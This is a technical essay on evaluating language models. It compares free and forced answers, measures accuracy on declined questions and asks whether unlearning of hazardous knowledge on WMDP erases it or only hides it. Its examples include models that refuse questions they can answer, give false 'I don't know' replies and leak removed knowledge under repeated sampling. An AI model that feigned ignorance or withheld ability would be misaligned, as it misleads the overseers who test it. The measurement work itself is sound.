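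A model may also recall a fact less reliably when a question reverses the order in which its training text usually states that fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts asked the usual way and 74% of those asked in reverse. In multiple choice, nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions than on the usual ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The models had evidently learned the connection but could not always use it to produce an answer.

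A model forced to choose a letter can therefore get credit for knowledge that it could not have put into an open-ended reply, even if it were willing to answer. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), which tests whether GPT-4o knows who wrote 9,108 academic papers, proposes a measure of this called the residual recognition rate. Among the papers whose authors the model fails to recall, this is the share for which it picks the correct authors from four options. Guessing alone would give 25%, so only the excess over 25% is evidence of recognition.

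How much the options help depends on the test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) put 220 questions to five models in both formats. Each model answered directly and through a set-up that combined several of its answers, and the figures below pool the two. The score is the share of unbiased replies on BBQ, a test of social bias, and the share of non-sycophantic replies on the test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

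| Test | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% |
| Facts about AI systems | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| BBQ (social bias) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% |

On MMLU, every model did better when given answer options, by 9.2 points on average, but this overstates how much recognizing the answer helps. Correcting for guessing reduces the multiple-choice score to 80.5% and the gap to 4.3 points. Three of the questions also referred to options that were missing from the open-ended version, and in some of the wrong open-ended replies the model asked for missing information. When Gringras left out those three questions, the gap in the direct runs fell from 8.8 points to 6.0. Making both corrections would leave only a small gap.

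*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports larger gaps. Multiple choice raised scores on news questions by about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 points for the much weaker GPT-4o mini, and it raised GPT-5's score on Arabic news by 32 points. Evaluators therefore can't convert a forced-choice score into an open-ended one by subtracting a fixed amount.

On BBQ, the models scored higher on open-ended questions than on multiple choice. Only about a fifth of the difference is explained by their being free to say that a passage does not give the answer. On the 28 questions where the passage did give the answer, the models scored 99.3% open-ended and 91.1% in multiple choice. Gringras warns that the scoring method changed along with the format, because a program extracted the letters from multiple-choice replies while another model judged the open-ended ones. A lenient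 judge could also have produced the higher open-ended scores, though a language model audited 30 BBQ replies and found no sign of leniency.

In a small follow-up, Gringras asked models for a definite choice in 20 combinations of model and BBQ question. The judge passed 12 of the replies, compared with all 20 when the models had answered freely. Gringras selected the 20 cases by their earlier results, not at random, and some replies still made no choice. Even so, the drop suggests that the freedom to hedge can account for part of a model's high open-ended safety score.

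### Answering without reasoning

Requiring a model to answer with a letter can also understate what it knows. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B, the source of most of the WMDP evidence, scored between 61% and 64% on MMLU when it had to give a letter immediately and about 70% when it reasoned first. Larger models show a similar loss. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), on problems where large models tend to do worse than small ones, the large models scored 61.7% with a bare answer and 66.5% with brief reasoning.

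Reasoning helps models recall facts as well as do calculations. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models did 6.9% worse on average at recalling facts when the researchers forced them to leave their reasoning empty. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning let models correctly answer simple one-step questions that they otherwise had almost no chance of getting right.

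The paper gives two reasons why generating text before answering helps a model recall facts. The extra tokens let the model do more computation, regardless of their content. Writing down related facts also helps the model recall the answer, although invented facts make a wrong answer more likely. A model that gets a factual question wrong when it has to answer at once may therefore still have the fact stored.

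The answer format can even reverse a comparison between models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) first found that further training lowered commonsense accuracy by 3.0 points, with a loss in all 12 trained versions. When the same 300 questions were asked again with only a letter allowed as the answer, the trained models scored 1.7 points higher than the original, and the paper withdrew the claim. But on logic questions, the letter-only prompt reduced the original model's accuracy to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing, so the test could no longer detect any ability in logic.

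Clues in the answer options raise Llama's WMDP score and the lack of reasoning lowers it, both by unknown amounts. These effects should be similar for the refused questions and the rest, unless the two groups differ in how guessable they are or how much reasoning they need. The similarity in accuracy between the groups is therefore more trustworthy than either group's score.

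## Comparing attempt rates with forced-answer accuracy

To explain why a model's score fell after a round of training, an evaluator needs both the attempt rate and the forced-answer accuracy, measured on the same questions before and after the training.

### The paired design

The full design has eight runs. The evaluator asks both the original model and the altered one every question twice, once leaving the model free to decline and once using constrained decoding to force an answer. The evaluator repeats these four runs on a harmless control subject, such as general biology if the main test is about dangerous viruses.

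The prompt and the displayed options should be the same in both conditions, so that only the permitted output differs. Neither condition should include an instruction to output only a letter, because Epifantsev and colleagues found that this instruction alone removes most refusals. If the free condition displays "unknown" as a fifth option, the forced condition should display it too, but the mask should block it.

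Adding an answer option can change a model's answers regardless of what the option says. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models true/false logic questions with and without an "Unknown" option. Adding the option lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it on 34.5% of questions. An option labeled with an unrelated word, such as "Cerulean", had nearly the same effect. On four-option questions, the models chose "Unknown" at most 7.4% of the time on any test.

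The grading rule also has to stay fixed across runs. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) took one model's answers to a set of school maths problems and rescored the same answers using a different rule for extracting the final answer. The score went from 23.2% to 56.6%.

### Accuracy on the declined questions

As before, forced-answer accuracy F depends on the attempt rate a, the accuracy on attempted questions α and the accuracy on declined questions δ:

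F = aα + (1 − a)δ

The free run already gives a and α, so the forced run adds only δ, the accuracy on declined questions. δ is also the most direct evidence of why the model declined. If the model gets these questions right about as often as the original model did, it has kept the knowledge. If it does no better than chance, it probably never had the answers or has lost them.

In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), Qwen3-8B could abstain when the documents it retrieved did not contain the answer. When forced to answer, it got 10.94% of the questions it had declined right, compared with 53.84% of the others. Chance accuracy is close to zero for free-form answers, so the model had mostly declined questions it could not answer.

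Ling and colleagues found a less clear-cut case. When they removed the "Unknown" option, their models got about 66% of the declined questions right, compared with 50% for guessing. Ling and colleagues call the abstentions a bias and not an inability, which is only partly right. The same models were correct on about 91% of the questions they attempted (calculated from the published averages), so they had mostly declined the harder ones. If the models guessed on every question they could not answer, they could answer about a third of the questions they had declined.

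### Three models with the same score

Suppose a model attempts 950 of 1,000 four-option questions and gets 760 right. Three altered versions of it, R, L and M, all score 32%.

| | Original | R | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 950 | 400 | 950 | 640 |
| Correct when free to decline | 760 | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 80% | 80% | 34% | 50% |
| Forced-answer accuracy | 78% | 77% | 33% | 50% |
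| Accuracy on declined questions | 40% (20 of 50) | 75% (450 of 600) | 20% (10 of 50) | 50% (180 of 360) |
| Forced-answer accuracy, corrected for chance | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

Model R has started refusing questions it can still answer. It declines 600 questions, gets 75% of them right when forced to answer, and has lost only one point of forced-answer accuracy. Model L attempts as many questions as the original but gets most of them wrong in both conditions, so it has lost ability. Its 50 declined questions are too few for a precise estimate, since 10 right out of 50 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 11% to 33%. Model M declines more often and has also lost ability.

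We can divide the 44-point fall in the overall score between refusal and lost ability. The overall score equals F − (1 − a)δ, where (1 − a)δ is the share of questions the model declined but would have got right. That share is 2% for the original, 45% for R, 1% for L and 18% for M.

| Change in overall score, in points | R | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| From lower forced-answer accuracy | −1 | −45 | −28 |
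| From correct answers withheld | −43 | +1 | −16 |
| Total | −44 | −44 | −44 |

These points include lucky guesses, so the corrected scores are a better measure of the remaining ability. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (Wang and Bagci, 2026) divides a damaged model's chance-corrected score by the intact model's. On that measure, R keeps 98% of the intact model's ability, M keeps 47% and L keeps 15%.

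The declined-question figures in the example come from subtraction, which assumes that each model is as accurate on the questions it attempts when forced to answer as when free to decline. If forcing lowers accuracy on those questions by x points, the calculated δ is too low by xa/(1 − a). A one-point drop therefore lowers δ by 0.7 points for R, 1.8 for M and 19 for L.

The assumption fails by several points in the data from Ling and colleagues. Subtracting their averages gives 58% accuracy on declined questions, but the models got about 66% when the researchers reran those questions. The two figures would agree if removing the option to decline lowered accuracy on the attempted questions by about 4 points. Pan and colleagues report that over 90% of questions answered under both free and forced prompts got the same mark, right or wrong. But their test was very hard, so agreement would be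 high even by chance. A model that gets 6% of its attempts right, as one of theirs did, would get the same mark under both prompts on 89% of questions even if its successes were random.

An evaluator who has the answers to individual questions can skip the subtraction and count how many of the forced answers to the declined questions are right. The fairest comparison is with the original model's forced accuracy on the same questions, which can be calculated from the same records. If the original got 90% of R's 600 declined questions right, R's 75% would suggest some loss of knowledge in the refused area, even though R's accuracy on the whole test barely changed.

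### Reading the combinations

| Attempt rate | Forced-answer accuracy | Accuracy on declined questions | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | Close to the original's on the same questions, and well above chance | More refusal, ability kept |
| Falls | Steady | Near chance, as the original's was on the same questions | Better-aimed abstention |
| Steady | Falls | Often too few to tell | Lost ability, or deliberate wrong answers |
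| Falls | Falls | Below the original's on the same questions | More refusal and lost ability |
| Rises | Steady | Any | Less refusal, no new knowledge |
| Rises | Falls | Any | Lost ability, partly or wholly hidden by more attempts |
| Steady | Steady | Any | No overall change, though individual answers may differ |

A rise in attempts and a fall in forced-answer accuracy are easy to miss when they occur together, because the overall score may not change. Suppose a cautious model attempts 600 of 1,000 questions, gets 480 right and scores 76% when forced to answer. After training, it attempts 960, again gets 480 right and scores 50% when forced to answer. The overall score is 48% both times, but forced-answer accuracy has fallen by about a third, or by half after correcting for chance.

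A fall in refusals does not always mean more attempts. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) sent four small models 100 harmful requests in English and in Somali. Llama-3.1-8B refused all of them in English and only 7 in Somali. But it complied with only 12 of the Somali requests, and its other 81 replies were in the wrong language, incoherent or off topic. An evaluator who counted every non-refusal as an attempt would have put the Somali attempt rate at 93%.

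Dahir then tried 50 harmless requests in Somali, and only 6% of Llama's replies were on topic. Low competence in Somali therefore explains much of the missing refusal. Another model, Aya-23-8B, refused 34% of the harmless requests, which a test using only harmful requests could not have shown.

### Subtracting the format cost

Training can make a model worse at answering in the forced format without affecting what it knows. The control subject provides an estimate of that cost. Writing T for the target subject and C for the control, the evaluator calculates

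D = (F_T,after − F_T,before) − (F_C,after − F_C,before)

D is a difference of differences. For example, if forced accuracy falls from 78% to 60% on virus questions and from 82% to 72% on general biology, D is −18 − (−10), or −8 percentage points. Ten points of the fall on virus questions are common to both subjects, and the other eight are specific to viruses.

The free run on the control subject shows what caused the shared ten-point drop. The model should attempt nearly all the harmless questions, so its accuracy in that run is a fair measure of ability. If that accuracy stayed at 82%, the forced-answer format caused the drop. If it also fell to 72%, the training damaged the model's knowledge of biology in general, and subtracting the ten points would hide that loss.

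The subtraction assumes that the format lowers accuracy equally on both subjects. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* is a counterexample, because its letter-only prompt suited commonsense questions but pushed logic scores below chance. A control that starts near chance also has little room to fall, so using one would underestimate the format's effect.

Wang and Bagci provide broader evidence that the costs differ. They damaged eight models with random noise, deletions and several compression methods, and tested them on 16 tasks in four answer formats. For each task and format they fitted

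c = exp(−n × h)

where c is the share of chance-corrected ability that remains, h the strength of the damage and n the fragility of that task in that format. In the typical model, n was 1.5 times as large for writing a short answer as for choosing among candidates under random damage, and 2.5 times as large for JSON. The format multiplied the fragility of each task by a similar factor, so it took away more points from fragile tasks than from robust ones.

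Suppose n × h is 0.1 for the control subject and 0.5 for the target when the model only has to choose. Requiring JSON multiplies both by 2.5.

| Ability remaining | Choosing | JSON | Format cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 90% | 78% | 13 points |
| Target | 61% | 29% | 32 points |

The answer format lowers the control's score by 13 points, calculated before rounding. Subtracting that drop from the target's would leave 19 points that are also due to the format, which the evaluator would mistake for lost knowledge. Having the model choose a single letter keeps this error small, because choosing was the most robust of the four formats. However, the study covers physical damage and compression, and safety training or unlearning may behave differently.

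Its results also help in selecting a control. A task's fragility depended on the answer margin, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most probable wrong one in the intact model. The margin explained a median of 63% of the variation in fragility between tasks, and in six of seven models it predicted fragility better than accuracy did. Capitals of well-known countries had some of the largest margins, and the models retained them longest, while MMLU knowledge questions were more fragile than average. Within a subject, the models lost facts with rare answers first. A good control for obscure virology would be harmless biology that is equally obscure and has a similar margin and starting score.

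The result can depend on the choice of control. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) uses a difference of differences to test whether Chinese and American models differ more on political requests than on other harmful ones. The comparison used 58 pairs of requests matched for severity. With four models from each country, the estimate was 18.4 percentage points. Without the two most permissive American models, it was −0.9. Neither estimate was statistically significant, and dropping two models changed the estimate so much that the data cannot settle the question. An evaluator comparing forced accuracies can test for the same weakness by repeating the calculation with a second control subject.

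### Intervals and tests for paired answers

Even a well-matched comparison is subject to chance, because a different sample of questions would have given different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the uncertainty from the difference on each question, not from the two average scores, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models and taking the differences cancels out this shared variation.

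Model R lost one point of forced accuracy, from 780 right answers to 770. Suppose b = 60 answers changed from right to wrong and c = 50 from wrong to right. The standard error of the difference, as a share of N questions, is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

which comes to 1.05 points. The 95% interval for the change runs from −3.1 to +1.1 points. Treating the two runs as unrelated would give a standard error of 1.87 points and an interval almost twice as wide.

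The bootstrap gives similar intervals without a formula. A program draws 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, with repeats allowed, recalculates the result, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The program has to include all the runs for each drawn question to preserve the pairing. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, but it is convenient for accuracy on declined questions, where the number of declined questions also varies, and for the difference of differences.

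If a test contains related questions, such as several paraphrases of each question, the resampling should draw whole groups, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. Miller found that ignoring groups made the standard error about three times too small on one reading test, which asks many questions about each passage.

McNemar's test (1947) checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other by more than chance would explain. It uses only the questions that one version of the model got right and the other got wrong. If the training had no net effect, each of these questions would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend calculating the exact binomial (coin-toss) probability and testing only for harm,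 which makes the test more sensitive to it.

For R, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 50, in either direction, would happen by chance about 39% of the time. In Dahir's study, by contrast, Gemma-2-9B refused 40 requests only in English and none only in Somali. A split that uneven would happen by chance about 2 times in a trillion. McNemar's test and the bootstrap can disagree in borderline cases. In *TEMPER* (2026), a study of emotional wording in maths problems, one result was significant by McNemar's test, but its bootstrap interval touched zero. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, reports both with one command.

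### Showing that ability is preserved

A result of 39% does not show that R kept its ability. A test on 20 questions would also usually find no significant difference, even after serious damage. To show that a model kept its ability, the evaluator has to state in advance the largest loss that would not matter, and then show that the true loss is smaller.

Singh describes the standard method, two one-sided tests. One is used to rule out a loss as large as the margin, and the other a gain as large. Both succeed at the usual 5% level if the 90% interval for the difference lies inside the margin. For R, that interval runs from −2.7 to +0.7 points, so the evaluator can claim that R's forced accuracy is within 3 points of the original's, but not within 2.

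The conclusion depends heavily on the choice of margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points. McNemar's test found differences between the languages for four models, but all were under 5 points, so the paper classes them as equivalent in practice. A 10-point margin would be far too wide for a claim that safety training had done no harm. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the smallest margin that its data support, so readers can decide whether it is small enough. For R, that margin would be 2.7 points.

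The number of questions needed depends on the margin m and on the share p of questions whose mark changes in either direction. For an 80% chance of success when the true difference is zero, Singh gives

n = (2.49/m)² × p

Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals from public records. On MMLU, the typical share of changed marks was 14%. At that rate, a margin of 3 points requires 962 questions, 2 points requires 2,164 and 1 point requires 8,656. If the share were the same on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, they would be enough for a 3-point margin but not for a 2-point one. Unlearning may change more answers than compression, which would raise the number of questions required.

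Very few published claims meet this standard. Singh examined 16 statements that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none specified a numerical margin chosen in advance.

A score can also stay the same while many answers change. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17% of the answers changed from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) calls such changes flips and treats them as a sign that a compressed model has diverged from the original. Kübler and colleagues object that flips often happen without any change to the model, because of small rounding errors. Running the original model twice shows how many of the flips are noise.

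### The Refusal Index

The counts from the paired runs show how much knowledge a model withholds and whether it declines the questions it would otherwise get wrong. Pan and colleagues' Refusal Index measures the latter as the rank correlation between declining and error.

The researchers estimate the correlation from two passes because measuring the underlying probabilities one question at a time takes a lot of computation. In the first pass, the model may decline to answer. In the second, it receives only the questions it declined, with ten worked examples and an instruction to always answer. Each question then falls into one of four groups, based on whether the model declined or attempted it in the first pass and whether its answer was right or wrong.

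The estimate again treats the tendency to decline and the tendency to be wrong as normally distributed, with correlation ρ. The model declines a question if the first tendency is above a threshold τ_R and answers wrongly if the second is above τ_W. If r is the share of questions declined and μ the share answered wrongly when every question gets an answer, then

τ_R = Φ⁻¹(1 − r) and τ_W = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

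where Φ⁻¹ gives the point on the normal curve that has a stated share of the area below it. A program then finds the value of ρ that best fits the four counts and converts it to a rank correlation:

Refusal Index = (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2)

In the three-model example, M declined 36% of the questions and would get 50% wrong if forced to answer. If declining were unrelated to error, 18% of questions would be both declined and wrong. The actual share is also 18%, so M's index is 0. For R, the expected share is 13.8% and the actual share is 15%, which gives an index of about 0.10. The original model's index is about 0.47, but this figure is uncertain because the model declined only 50 questions.

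The original model mostly declined questions it found hard, while R and M refuse almost regardless of difficulty. The index adds this information to forced-answer accuracy but cannot replace that measure, because R and M have nearly the same index even though M has lost half its ability.

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models from 2025 or earlier on five sets of factual questions. Their SimpleQA results for four of the models show that the index depends little on the other measures.

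| | Correct | Declined | Accuracy on attempted questions | Refusal Index (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 85% | 58% | 0.52 (0.45 to 0.60) |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 16% | 50% | 32% | 0.42 (0.36 to 0.49) |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 6% | 36% | 0.28 (0.19 to 0.37) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 41% | 14% | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.20) |

Claude Sonnet 4 has the highest index of the four and nearly the lowest overall score. Across all 16 models, accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index, and a model's developer predicted the index better than its size did. The average index for five open models fell from about 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.3 when the documents supplied with the question lacked the answer or contradicted each other.

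The index is designed not to change when a model merely becomes more cautious. Across Pan and colleagues' four refusal prompts, it varied by 9% of its average on SimpleQA, compared with 19% for accuracy on attempted questions and 31% for the overall score. It also agreed well with a method that asks each question 100 times. However, it ranked the models less consistently across tests than the simpler measures did, and outperformed them only after the researchers removed the effects of accuracy and refusal rate.

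The published interval for Gemma-3-12B runs from −0.07 to 0.19 and does not contain the model's own index of 0.25, so at least one of those numbers is wrong. The normal curve fitted better on average than three alternatives, but this is weak support because only one number is left to fit once r and μ are fixed.

The second pass relies on a prompt, and Pan and colleagues count any remaining refusals as wrong answers. This makes little difference for models that rarely refuse when told to answer, but it could matter for a model like R. If R still refused 60 of its 600 declined questions, and would have got them right as often as the rest, its measured accuracy on declined questions would fall from 75% to 67.5%, and its index would rise. Constrained decoding avoids this bias, which is another reason to use it where policy refusals are common.

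### The minimum set of numbers

A reader can check a claim about refusal or lost ability if the evaluator publishes the following for the target and control subjects, before and after the change:

- The number of questions, and how many the model got right, got wrong and declined when free to do so. Filtered and unparseable replies need their own counts.
- Forced-answer accuracy, both raw and corrected for chance, with the method of forcing and the number of replies that still gave no answer.
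- Accuracy on declined questions, the number of such questions, and the original model's forced accuracy on the same ones.
- The number of forced answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, with an interval for the difference.
- For any claim that ability is unchanged, the margin and the date on which the evaluator chose it.

The attempt rate, the accuracy on attempted questions and the Refusal Index can all be calculated from these counts. Publishing the result for each question as well lets others repeat the paired tests or try a different margin. For hazardous subjects, a question number and a mark are enough, so the questions and answers need not be released.

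## Whether unlearned knowledge is gone or withheld

The usual evidence that unlearning has worked is a WMDP accuracy near the chance level of 25%. Training can lower a model's accuracy to 25% by erasing the knowledge, by teaching the model to avoid the subject, or by damaging the model so badly that it can't take a multiple-choice test. Forcing the model to answer is less decisive here than in other evaluations, because unlearning methods also lower accuracy on forced answers.

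### The same score from opposite causes

Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, compared several unlearning methods on one open model, Qwen3-14B. They used each method to remove knowledge of hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry in turn, with MMLU as the control subject.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 79.6% | 74.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.5% | 23.9% |
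| RMU | 46.1% | 59.9% |
| O³ | 25.6% | 61.9% |
| ICCU | 28.9% | 73.3% |

Gradient ascent trains the model to assign low probability to the unwanted text. Here it reduced the model's scores to chance on everything tested, so the biology score is not evidence of an effect specific to biology. ICCU, Pan and Wang's proposed method, reached nearly the same biology score without changing the model's weights.

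ICCU sorts the material to be forgotten into groups, and a language model writes a short rule describing each group. Software compares each incoming question with the groups. If the question is close to one of them, the software adds the nearest rules to the prompt, with an instruction to choose an extra option, E, if the question matches a rule. The model refused 91% of the biology questions, 89% of the cybersecurity questions and 97% of the chemistry questions.

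If refusals counted as wrong, the cybersecurity score could not exceed about 11%, but the published figure is 28.7%. That figure fits a scoring rule that credits each refused question with a quarter of a mark. If the model answers the other questions as well as the original did, its score is

0.888 × 0.25 + 0.112 × 0.579 = 0.287

The chance-level score therefore almost entirely reflects how often the model refuses. Pan and Wang acknowledge that the knowledge stays in the weights, and anyone who deletes the rules gets the original model back. The method is the only one in the table that removes nothing, yet it looks best by the usual standard of a low WMDP score and a high MMLU score.

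### How RMU and NPO change a model

Two of the most widely tested methods do change the weights. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activity. For each piece of hazardous text x, it reduces

‖M(x) − c·u‖²

where M(x) is the activity at a chosen layer, u a fixed random direction and c a number that sets the strength. A second term keeps the activity on harmless text close to what it was before. When the subject is hazardous, the later layers then receive something closer to noise.

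Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) works on the output. It reduces

(2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p is the probability that the model gives to a piece of hazardous text, p₀ the probability that an unchanged copy gives to it, and β a setting that controls how sharply the penalty changes. The loss shrinks as the text becomes less likely than it was originally. Neither formula specifies what the model should write instead.

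### A fifth option

In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, using WMDP's biology questions. The NPO version scored 26%. To find out why, they added a fifth answer option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer".

| Zephyr-7B-beta | Chose one of the four answers | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 12.4% |
| After RMU | 37.5% | 62.5% |
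| After NPO | 5.8% | 94.2% |

The NPO version scored 26% without the fifth option. Simple avoidance would have left these forced answers intact, so it doesn't seem to explain this behavior, even though the behavior looks like avoidance. Reisizadeh and colleagues call the result "over-forgetting" and suggest that overly aggressive training disrupted the model's ability to select an answer. They also say NPO effectively removed the knowledge.

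I don't think the test supports that second claim. When the researchers asked for free-form answers, the NPO version mostly wrote gibberish. It answered a question about contaminated peanuts with placeholder symbols and a request to review a kitchen appliance. A model that writes gibberish can't demonstrate knowledge of any subject, so its failure to answer biology questions is weak evidence that it has lost its knowledge of biology.

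Another difficulty is that Reisizadeh and colleagues scored the options by the probability of their full text, not their letters. Training that makes biological language improbable will favour a plain English apology over four technical answers, whatever the apology means. An irrelevant sentence in its place might have scored just as high.

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) ran that control in *Unlearners Can Lie*, although their models answered with a letter. The last option was "I don't know" in one version and an unrelated sentence, such as "I like the weather in California", in the other. The results below are for an open 8-billion-parameter model, which the paper calls Llama-3-8B in one place and Qwen3-8B in another.

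| Version of the model | Chose "I don't know" | Chose the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.14% | 2.36% |
| NPO | 71.01% | 71.12% |
| NPO with SAM, a variant | 57.14% | 57.14% |

The original model's choices depended on what the option meant, unlike those of the NPO versions. The figure of 57.14% is four sevenths, and Gu and colleagues list seven prompt formats. The standard deviation across formats for this model, 49.49 points, is what would result if it always chose the last option in four formats and never in the other three. When they moved the special option to a random position, the NPO version chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7%. Both rates are close to the 20% expected if the content of the options has no effect on the choice.

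General damage is a better explanation for NPO than either erasure or avoidance. On Zephyr, Gu and colleagues found that NPO lowered the MMLU score from 58.5% to 43.7%, the number of correct answers on a set of general questions from 1,591 to 53, and instruction-following from 99% to zero. They argue that the objective in NPO, like that in plain gradient ascent, has no limit. This is true of gradient ascent, but the NPO loss above approaches its minimum of zero as p approaches zero. Their theory is therefore incomplete, but the damage they measured does not depend on it.

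RMU did much less general damage, but its fifth-option result differed widely between two studies that tested it on Zephyr with WMDP biology questions. The RMU version chose "I don't know" 62.5% of the time when Reisizadeh and colleagues compared the text of the options, and 8.8% of the time when Gu and colleagues asked for a letter. I would not use either figure to measure how often the model detects that it lacks the knowledge to answer.

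### Honest and dishonest forgetting

Gu and colleagues consider an unlearned model honest if it still answers well and honestly on everything it was meant to retain, has actually lost the removed knowledge, and consistently responds that it doesn't know when asked about the removed subject. They consider it dishonest if it confidently reconstructs the removed facts, makes up replacements, or first responds that it doesn't know but stops doing so when the question is reworded.

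None of the nine methods tested on WMDP biology met the standard. For free-form questions, the evaluation measured how often the model declined. Each model that declined was then asked whether it was really sure that it didn't know, and a "yes" or another refusal counted as consistent. A model that generally tends to say yes would pass this check too easily.

| Zephyr-7B-beta | Declined at first | Declined and stood by it |
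|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then training to say "I don't know" | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |

RMU alone almost never produced an admission of ignorance. Its output could instead be made up, as in one description of the withdrawn painkiller Vioxx. Even the 1.4% of replies flagged as refusals may contain no real ones, because the detection program wrongly flagged about 2.3% of other replies in a separate check.

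For their own method, ReVa, Gu and colleagues averaged the internal activity of an RMU-trained model on 20 unanswerable questions, such as the number of neurons in a particular man's brain. They then trained the model to show this pattern on hazardous text, in place of RMU's random direction. The model refuses less often under repeated questioning. In a longer test, the share of questions it declined fell from 64% in the first round to 25% in the fifth.

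Forcing a model to answer helps show whether its "I don't know" is true. Gu and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter model to say "I don't know" without any other unlearning. It then declined 15% of the free-form questions, but its multiple-choice accuracy was 70.7%, down only slightly from 71.1%, so most of these admissions were probably false. After RMU and ReVa, Zephyr's multiple-choice accuracy fell from 64.7% to 30.6%, so its admissions were mostly true.

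The training taught the model to react to a subject, so its reaction isn't evidence that it drew on what it knew. The reaction happened to match the truth because RMU had been applied first. When the researchers applied ReVa without RMU, accuracy stayed at 64.7% and the model declined only 2.4% of the questions.

### The accuracy that ideal removal would leave

A perfectly unlearned model should score above 25% if some of the test questions are harmless. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, compare cybersecurity scores with a target range for an ideal model instead of with chance. If h is the share of harmless questions and q the original model's accuracy on them, the target is

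hq + (1 − h) × 0.25

Suppose reviewers read 128 of the questions and judge 20 of them harmless, so h is 15.6%. If the original model gets 60% of the harmless questions right, ideal removal leaves an accuracy of about 30%. If it gets all of them right, ideal removal leaves 37%. Because the sample is small, the true harmless share could be anywhere from about 10% to 23%, which puts the 30% estimate between 29% and 33%.

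Clues in the options further raise the score a model can get without knowing the subject. The longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP's biology questions, so a model that knew no biology could score 42% by always choosing it. An evaluator should therefore be suspicious of a score of exactly 25%, which is what a model gets by naming the same letter every time.

On Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, RMU lowered cybersecurity accuracy by 24.0 points, while LIRA, Easley and Farquhar's method, lowered it by 21.2 points and reached the target range. By the usual rule that a larger drop is better, RMU did slightly better. With a floor above 25%, however, the extra 2.8 points may be noise or harmless knowledge that RMU destroyed. RMU's outputs also often contained nonsense, which LIRA's training is meant to avoid.

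### Why chance accuracy is not proof of removal

An unlearned model may still have the knowledge even if it scores no better than a model without it would and still does well on the control subject. Choosing the letter of a multiple-choice answer can draw on the knowledge differently from writing an answer out.

In one of Easley and Farquhar's experiments, a model became very unlikely to write out the answers it had been trained to forget, but could still recognize them in multiple-choice questions. They trained Gemma 2 9B with gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the unwanted text with ordinary training on the rest. This raised the cross-entropy of the forgotten answers, a measure of how improbable they are under the model, by 35.5, which is a huge increase. Multiple-choice accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. An evaluator who saw only the free-form results would have concluded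 that the knowledge was gone.

The reverse can also happen. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe an RMU version that chose a wrong option and then, in their view, revealed relevant biology in its written reply. (On the paper's own scale, the grade this reply received means that it leaked nothing, so the example is doubtful.)

LIRA shows how a model could keep knowledge that no question can draw out. A classifier learns to recognise, from the activity in the first two thirds of the model's layers, whether a request calls for the unwanted knowledge. Training then changes the model until the classifier can no longer tell, and the process repeats with a retrained classifier. Requests for the unwanted knowledge end up looking almost the same inside the model as ordinary ones. Training mainly changes how the model represents the question, so whatever it would have used to answer may be untouched.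 Easley and Farquhar acknowledge that the knowledge may only have been "rendered inexpressible".

### Asking many times

A model that usually withholds an answer may still give it occasionally. Reisizadeh and colleagues measure this with leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing of k responses to the same question. An answer with a 1% chance of appearing in each response has a 72% chance of appearing at least once in 128. The researchers generated 200 responses per question and found that leakage rose steeply with k for nearly every unlearning method, especially when unlikely tokens were not excluded from sampling.

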